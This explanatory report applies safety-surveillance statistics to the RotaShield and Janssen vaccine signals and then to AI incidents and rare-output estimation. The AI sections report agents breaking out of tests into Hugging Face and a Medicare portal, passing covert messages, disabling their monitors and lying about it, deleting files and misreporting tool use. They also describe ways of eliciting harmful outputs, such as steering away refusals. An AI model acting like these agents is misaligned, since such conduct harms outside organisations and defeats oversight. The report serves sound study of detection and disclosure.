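The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and received its US licence on 31 August 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others had developed *intussusception*, in which one segment of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it led the CDC's vaccine advisers to recommend monitoring.

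By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given rotavirus vaccine, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Before the vaccine was introduced, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. One week after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 28,800 infant-years, so about 15 cases would have occurred in those weeks even if the vaccine had no effect (CDC gave a range of 14 to 16). Only 11 of the reported infants had both received the vaccine before June and fallen ill within a week.

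The count was therefore below the number expected by chance, and it was alarming only if many cases had gone unreported. By the limits in the table above, 11 reports would be a signal if fewer than 4.3 were expected, which would require a capture probability below about 29%. The count would have been a signal at the 15% typical for serious reactions, but not at 50%.

The timing was more persuasive, because all 12 infants who fell ill within a week of a dose did so between the third and seventh day. If parents and doctors had just been quick to blame a recent vaccination, some cases should have appeared on the first two days. If onset were equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of no cases in the first two would be about 2%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was found in the data rather than predicted.

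Two studies that tracked the number of doses given also found more cases than expected. In northern California, the health insurer Kaiser Permanente had given 16,627 doses and found one case within a week of vaccination, compared with 0.14 expected from its own rate among unvaccinated infants. Minnesota had three cases in the week after about 53,000 doses, compared with 0.5 expected from the New York rate. CDC considered both studies too small to establish a difference, but on 16 July it recommended postponing vaccination until November. The delay would do little harm, because more data were due within months and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

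The decision came ten and a half months after the licence and seven months after the first report. Confirmation followed by October, when the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) describes two studies that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine:

- A case-control study in 19 states compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times as high as without the vaccine (95% interval: 13 to 110).
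- A cohort study used the records of 463,277 children in health plans, 56,253 of them vaccinated. It found a 30-fold increase over the same days (9 to 105).

The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 doses. At 1.5 million doses, the size at detection was therefore about 150 cases.

### Janssen, 2021

The FDA authorised Janssen's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing its use after six reports of blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. By then Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, according to CDC and FDA (2021).

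Clots and low platelets are each well known, but the combination is so rare that six reports stood out. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) does not give an expected background count. By the limits in the table above, six reports would be a signal if fewer than 1.6 were expected, or about one per four million doses. Nobody had reported the combination after either of the two mRNA vaccines then in use in the United States, but doctors in Europe had recently described it after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses technology similar to that of the vaccine in the six reports.

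Reporting was not purely voluntary, because the emergency authorisation obliged health-care providers to report life-threatening events, as Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. By 25 April, VAERS had processed 13,725 reports about the vaccine, and reviewers had confirmed 17 cases of the wider syndrome, which includes clots elsewhere in the body. Of the processed reports, 97% described non-serious reactions such as headaches and fever.

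Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, later counted 54 cases in 14.1 million doses, or 3.8 per million. Of these patients, 39 had been vaccinated before the pause, but some of them fell ill only after it began, so the size at detection was at most about 39 recognised cases. RotaShield's harm, intussusception, was about 26 times as common per dose, but its size at detection was larger because it also occurs without the vaccine.

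Confirmation worked differently than it had for RotaShield. Physicians checked each patient's medical records, and the reported rate was the number of cases divided by the number of doses given. Oliver and colleagues judged the link causal because the syndrome was distinctive, the cases clustered soon after vaccination and there was a plausible mechanism. A cohort like RotaShield's would have been too small to help, since 56,253 vaccinated people would produce only 0.2 cases at the reported rate. The true rate could be higher, because the reported rate excludes any unreported cases.

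The first cases gave a misleading picture of who was at risk. Thirteen of the first 15 patients were women aged 18 to 49 and none were men, but 17 of the eventual 54 patients were men.

### Why common harms can stay hidden

Suppose a million people take a drug for a year. The drug gives 50 of them a syndrome that almost never occurs otherwise and raises the number of heart attacks by 20%, from 10,000 to 12,000. With a capture probability of 6%, the regulator receives three reports of the syndrome, enough to attract attention. It also receives 720 reports of heart attacks instead of 600. The drug has caused 40 times as many heart attacks as cases of the syndrome, but a capture probability of 7.2% without any added risk would produce the same 720 reports. In practice, doctors would probably report even fewer heart attacks, because nothing about any one of them suggests that the drug caused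 it.

Health records can reveal such an excess. If the background rate is known exactly, MaxSPRT needs roughly 200 expected heart attacks to detect a 20% increase, which means following about 20,000 people for a year. But people who take a drug often differ from those who don't. If they already had a 20% higher risk, the test would signal just as strongly even if the drug were harmless, and more data would strengthen the false result. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) therefore makes separate corrections for this bias and for repeated testing.

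Harms that begin gradually or long after treatment are even harder to detect because cases don't cluster in the week after treatment. Clinical trials could reveal some of these harms, but their published results are often incomplete. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of trial reports in six leading medical journals that found 27% of articles gave no information on severe adverse events. It also describes documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

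### Publicity and the cost of an alarm

An announcement can quickly raise the share of cases that are reported. VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception when CDC suspended RotaShield. By the end of 1999 it had 112, all with onset before 15 August. None of the affected children had received the vaccine after the suspension, so many of the added reports probably described earlier cases that doctors or parents had not previously reported. Iskander and colleagues estimated under-reporting at about 50%. If that figure applies to the final total, only about 7% of cases had been reported to VAERS when CDC suspended the vaccine.

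Reports that arrive after an announcement can't confirm the suspicion that prompted it. In the liver-failure example, a news story that doubled only the reports of liver failure after the new drug would raise the ratio from 4 to almost 8 with no change in risk. Analysts can separate the reports made before the announcement from those made after it, but they can find out whether the risk is real only from records that don't depend on anyone's suspicion.

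Publicity can also help patients. The alert about Janssen's vaccine warned doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a standard drug for other clots. Among recognised cases, five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. The share who died did not fall, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

False signals are unavoidable in a large programme. If a programme applies MaxSPRT to 20 harmless combinations of vaccine and illness, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, it will produce one false signal on average. An investigation may take only staff time, but a public pause can do lasting damage to confidence even when the harm is real. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% a week later. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether the pause also reduced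 willingness to be vaccinated at all.

The advisory committee voted on 23 April to resume vaccination with a warning. Its models predicted that six more months of use would cause 26 cases of the clotting syndrome and prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. The balance was much closer for women under 50, for whom a million doses would prevent six deaths and cause seven cases of the syndrome. By December, the estimated risk for women under 50 had barely changed, at about eight cases per million doses instead of seven, but it was much easier to avoid because mRNA vaccines were widely available. The committee unanimously recommended them over Janssen's.

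## How late do AI incident reports reveal a problem?

AI incidents also become known largely because someone notices and chooses to report them. They include actual harm, such as a hacked server, and warning signs, such as an *agent* (an AI model that carries out tasks using tools like a web browser) hiding its mistakes. Medical researchers can check voluntary reports against data from hospitals that monitor every patient. AI has no established equivalent, so the share of incidents that each reporting channel captures is mostly unknown.

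### Who finds an AI incident?

Developers can record everything their models do on their own servers, so their monitoring could in principle capture nearly every incident there. It misses incidents where the monitor isn't running or where other people run a model on their own computers. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have caught this behaviour, but the test environment did not have them.

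Agents may also interfere with the monitor. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two cases from October 2026. One agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and another removed its own monitor and then denied it. Monitoring therefore probably catches a smaller share of such behaviour than of ordinary errors.

Victims can report only incidents that affect them and that they notice. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after it ended, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned of a smaller intrusion only when OpenAI emailed it. Victims also cannot report a model that hides mistakes during training, because this happens inside the company developing it.

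Outside testers can find only what happens in their tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Investigators are also limited by what a developer asks them to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face case, but only events between 7 and 13 July.

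Journalists and independent researchers rely on traces that agents leave in public. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A simple control chart would have raised an alarm if anyone had been watching the site. The group published its findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But OpenAI officials had already known about the episode and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The researchers therefore sped up disclosure but did not help OpenAI detect the problem sooner.

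Public databases collect incidents that have already appeared elsewhere. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face intrusion as incident 1604 and groups 12 reports under it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news articles. Its entries include *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). These databases help researchers avoid counting the same incident twice, but they can't include incidents that nobody has published. The number of entries also rises when the press covers incidents more, even if they are no more common.

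Mandatory reports could capture every case that meets the legal threshold if the developer knows about it and obeys the law, but outsiders may still learn little from them. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki case but would not give the date, according to Fortune (2026).

### How long did recent cases take?

The table gives dates for six cases or groups of cases. If the date of discovery isn't known, the third column gives the latest possible date.

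| Case | Event | Noticed by the developer | Disclosed | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet in order to cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | about 11 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May 2026 | By September | September | about 4 months |
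| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 83 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents disable monitors | 3 and 6 October 2026 | By 20 October | 20 October | 17 and 14 days |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life, dates the Gemini test to May. The Google row is the least certain because it relies on brief press accounts.

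Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later. (Some accounts imply a total of 84 days rather than 83 because they count from the US date of the intrusion, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.) The message went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the case four days later.

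Detection in the Hugging Face case looks fast only if the delay is measured from the intrusion itself. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new message board the next day.

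OpenAI recognised the full problem 69 days after the first message. Its systems had flagged parts of it several times, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. The failure was in recognition, the last step in the capture probability, so a more sensitive alarm would have made little difference.

A developer can also recognise an incident and then wait to publish it. On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports, including the one on the file upload from October 2025. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the reports came 38 to 153 days after OpenAI discovered the behaviour, with a median of 114 days. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards.

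OpenAI published the reports together with its new disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The two October cases came out within 12 business days, even counting from the event. However, the policy sets no fixed limit for complex cases, which are often the ones that affect outsiders.

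### Correcting for incidents that are not yet public

A table compiled on 20 October 2026 can include only those October 2026 incidents that came out within 20 days, so their short delays don't show that disclosure has become much faster. An October 2026 incident that took as long to emerge as the file upload of October 2025 would not appear until September 2027. Statisticians call this omission of recent events with long delays *right truncation*, and it makes a list's average delay too short.

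Suppose ten incidents happen every quarter. Developers disclose four of them in the same quarter, three in the next and three in the one after that. At the end of the third quarter, the public record includes all ten incidents from the first quarter, seven from the second and four from the third.

| Quarter of the event | Disclosed in the same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Known so far |
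|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | not yet | 7 |
| Third | 4 | not yet | not yet | 4 |

The 21 known incidents have an average delay of 12/21, or 0.57 quarters, which is about 52 days. The true average is 0.9 quarters, or about 82 days. An analyst can recover it by starting with the longest delay:

1. Only incidents from the first quarter have had time to show a two-quarter delay. Three of the ten took that long, so developers disclose 70% within one quarter.
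2. Incidents from the first two quarters have had time to show a one-quarter delay. Of the 14 that came out within one quarter, eight came out in the same quarter as the event. The share disclosed in the same quarter is therefore 8/14 of 70%, or 40%.
3. The seven known incidents from the second quarter are thus 70% of the total, and the four from the third are 40%. Both totals come to ten, so nine incidents are still to emerge.

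Insurers use the same method to estimate claims for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

The bias is worse if incidents are becoming more common, because a larger share of them is recent. If 10, 20 and 40 incidents happened in the three quarters, with the same delays, only 40 of the 70 would be public. The average delay for those 40 would be 34 days, but the average for all 70 would still be 82.

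The correction cannot account for delays longer than the period the list covers. If some incidents take three years to come out, a nine-month list contains no sign of them. The correction also assumes that disclosure habits stay the same, but OpenAI released a backlog of six cases on one day and promised to be faster in future. With only a handful of real cases, the corrected figures would be very uncertain.

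A simpler way to check whether disclosure is speeding up is to count how many of each month's incidents were disclosed within 30 days, leaving out months that ended less than 30 days ago. This gives old and new incidents the same amount of time to be disclosed, but the count would also rise if incidents became more common.

### How many incidents does nobody report?

The correction for right truncation covers only incidents that will eventually become public. To estimate how many remain unknown, an analyst can compare two lists of incidents using *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

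Suppose a developer's monitor finds 68 incidents and outside researchers find 42, with 21 on both lists. The monitor found half of the researchers' incidents. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 68 incidents are half of the total, which is therefore 136. In general:

estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists

The two lists contain 89 different incidents between them, so about 47 are missing from both.

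This estimate is valid only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Lists of AI incidents are unlikely to be independent, because some incidents are much easier to notice than others. In the example, there might really be 400 incidents, 40 of them easy to notice and 360 hard to notice.

| | Actual number | Found by the monitor | Found by researchers | Found by both, on average |
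|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 32 (80%) | 24 (60%) | 19.2 |
| Quiet | 360 | 36 (10%) | 18 (5%) | 1.8 |
| Total | 400 | 68 | 42 | 21 |

The lists are the same size as before and have the same overlap, so the formula again gives 136. But 311 incidents are missing from both lists, not 47. The lists overlap heavily because both contain the conspicuous cases, and the analyst wrongly concludes from the overlap that the monitor finds half of all incidents. Quiet incidents that neither channel could find would not affect the estimate.

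The same error arises when one list copies from the other. If a database copies every incident that a developer announces, it will contain all of the developer's cases, and the formula will make the database look complete. The estimate can also be too high if journalists prefer cases that a developer has not announced, because this reduces the overlap between the lists.

Analysts must also decide which entries describe the same incident. Reports first described the Hugging Face intrusion as an attack by an unknown party, and five days later as an escape by OpenAI's agents. If analysts failed to match three of the 21 shared incidents in the example, the estimate would rise from 136 to about 159.

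A developer could avoid most of the dependence by building one of the lists from a random sample. Reviewers would read randomly chosen agent runs without seeing what the monitor had flagged, then check what share of the incidents they found was also on the monitor's list. This would measure the monitor's sensitivity for any incident that a careful reader can recognise. When incidents are rare, however, reviewers would have to read many runs. If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, they would have to read about 200,000 to find 20.

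### What must developers report, and when?

Three laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents. Under each law, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of the incident.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
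| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury or death, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | When the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |

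Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires only that developers report incidents without undue delay. The specific deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. It allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fortune mistakenly attributes the two-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55.

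California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent that removed its monitor in October and then denied it might count as this kind of deception, but it is debatable whether its behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

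Most of the cases in the table would probably not meet the American thresholds. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may not learn of an incident even if it is reported promptly.

A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident can shorten the time it takes to disclose the incident, but not the time it takes to detect it. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case by 27 August, 69 days after the intrusion instead of 83. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced the total to 57 days, and an immediate report to 54. OpenAI took about seven months to notice the file upload of October 2025, and no deadline of this kind would have shortened that delay.

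Such a deadline could even delay detection, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Legislators could counter this by requiring developers to search their records at fixed intervals. If a monthly search reliably found incidents, it would detect them about 15 days after they happened on average, and never much more than a month after. A law could instead count the deadline from the incident itself, but then a developer might break the law without knowing that anything had happened.

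### Should the threshold be broad or narrow?

A broad reporting threshold would cover near misses and odd behaviour as well as serious harm. The best argument for it is that a disaster may have harmless precursors. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May harmed nobody, so they would not have met any threshold based on harm, but agents used the same technique in July to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported the messages in May, an outside expert might have recognised the danger.

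Broad thresholds also give developers less discretion over which incidents to report. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed its role the day after discovering it. It classified the wiki posts as misalignment, or behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions, and did not announce them. OpenAI explained this difference in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* and conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices.

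The main argument for a narrow threshold is that a broad one may produce more reports than the recipient can read. Suppose a regulator can investigate 20 reports a month. Under a narrow threshold it receives 20 a month, of which five reveal a serious problem, and it finds all five. Under a broad threshold it receives 500 a month, of which 15 reveal a serious problem. If it picks 20 at random, it will find an average of 0.6 of those 15. If it works through them in order of arrival, a report submitted at the end of the first month will wait two years.

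The regulator in this example does better with the broad threshold only if it can rank the reports. To find more than five serious problems, it has to choose reports that are over eight times as likely as the average report to be serious. Vaccine regulators could sort reports this way for the Janssen clots because the combination of symptoms was distinctive. AI incidents do not yet have equally clear categories, and an early report may contain too little detail to categorize.

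The Medicare case suggests that even one report can be hard to handle. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness and initially rated the incident as low-impact. Eight days later, the prime minister publicly called the situation unacceptable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

A lawmaker could combine the two approaches by requiring urgent reports of serious harm and periodic counts of all other incidents by type. OpenAI's policy has a similar division. Any employee can flag a case, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that OpenAI does not have to publish every unusual output.

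Periodic counts would let a regulator use methods such as CUSUM to look for a rise in minor incidents, which no single urgent report could reveal. The regulator would also need to know how many agent runs each developer carried out and how many it checked. Otherwise, a company that doubled its monitoring could appear to have models that misbehave twice as often.

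## How can rare dangerous capabilities and behaviours of AI models be found in time?

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, so developers also test models before releasing them. A harmful behaviour may appear in so few responses that a small test misses it. A dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon, may reach a dangerous level between tests. Examining more responses helps developers find rare behaviours. To keep up with growing capabilities, they need to test more often or take precautions earlier.

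### Why is a clean test of 10,000 queries weak evidence?

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 queries and finds no harmful response. By the rule of three, the developer can rule out only rates above 0.03%. A rate just below that would still produce almost 300,000 harmful responses in a billion queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day.

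| Rate of harmful responses | Chance that 10,000 queries reveal any | Average number in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |

Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a billion responses would take about three billion responses without it, and a person or a program would have to check every one. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent after release. They propose adapting methods that physicists and chemists use to estimate the probabilities of rare events.

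### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single response shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query. These probabilities can show that one set of 1,000 queries is riskier than another even when neither set produces a harmful response. For example, the riskiest query might have a one-in-20 chance of producing a harmful response in the first set and a one-in-a-billion chance in the second.

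The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

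The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. They motivate this choice by analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

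With this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase should shrink it by a third again.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | |
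|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to chance in the few highest scores. If the second measurement had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

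A developer also needs to know the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment is harmful. This can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the model will give ten harmful responses on average.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological hazards. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base versions of both. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating responses.

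The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts about 90,000 queries based on 900, the share was 86%. However, the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points.

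A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they give the developer false confidence.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers may not match what it would do in practice.

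All these forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Nobody has checked a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also apply the method to live traffic, which would shorten the extrapolation. Developers would refit the line as queries arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

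### Estimating the probability for a single query

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each query, and a small probability takes many samples to measure. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a developer who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

Such small probabilities are common. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models, without using tricks to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so testing one response per request did not reveal the difference between the two models.

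The researchers reduce the number of responses needed with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample responses from that, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. The estimate from *k* responses is

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × sum over harmful responses of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A few hundred responses from the unsafe version can be enough for this estimate because so many of them are harmful.

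Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by *activation steering*, changing the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They compare these numbers for harmful and harmless requests, find the direction of difference most consistently linked to refusal, and partly remove it. The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original. If it rarely gives a harmful response that the original gives relatively often, most samples will miss that response and the estimate will usually be too low. They therefore let the original model influence the choice of words or take over after the first part of a response. They choose the settings with a trial run on a tenth of the queries.

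Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For instance, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. But they checked their estimates against only 10,000 direct samples per query, which would contain one harmful response on average at that probability. They also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful responses. The method is therefore well tested for probabilities around 1 in 1,000, but much less so for the far smaller ones it also estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

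Errors by the program that judges whether each response is harmful also limit the estimate's accuracy. If the program wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless responses as harmful, the estimated rate can't fall below about 1 in 1,000, however many responses the developer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers usually can't apply it to commercial models.

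*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer outputs, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many examples of the model's internal state, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the examples at each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion.

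They tested this only on very small models, with one, two or four layers, and the event was the model outputting a particular next word or word fragment. Their method was usually more accurate than the best existing method when underestimates and overestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic behaviour might therefore prefer the existing method despite its lower accuracy, just as an operator who fears misses sets a low cut-off.

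### How much does the wording matter?

Even a good estimate for one query may be far off for similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to deceive the model under test. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions, that rewording alone would make the average probability at least 0.7%, several thousand times the estimate for the original wording.

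Testing more versions of a request helps. The researchers randomly split all 7,725 rewritten requests into a test set and a deployment set, and used the test set to predict the chance that the deployment set would contain a request above a given level of risk. The predictions were reliable, but the task was fairly easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and the random split put versions of the same request in both.

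These methods all assume that the test queries resemble those the model will later receive. Jones and colleagues assume in their mathematics that both sets come from the same source. But later queries can differ from the test queries, because attackers can study a model's refusals and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve.

### Testing on real conversations

Developers can get realistic test queries by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this with users' conversations with an earlier model. It removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts the misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations so that the researchers can compare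 the forecast with what happened.

They used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and applied it retrospectively to earlier models. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because they had an advantage only for rates that changed substantially.

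The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. This was mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, not because users' requests had changed. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

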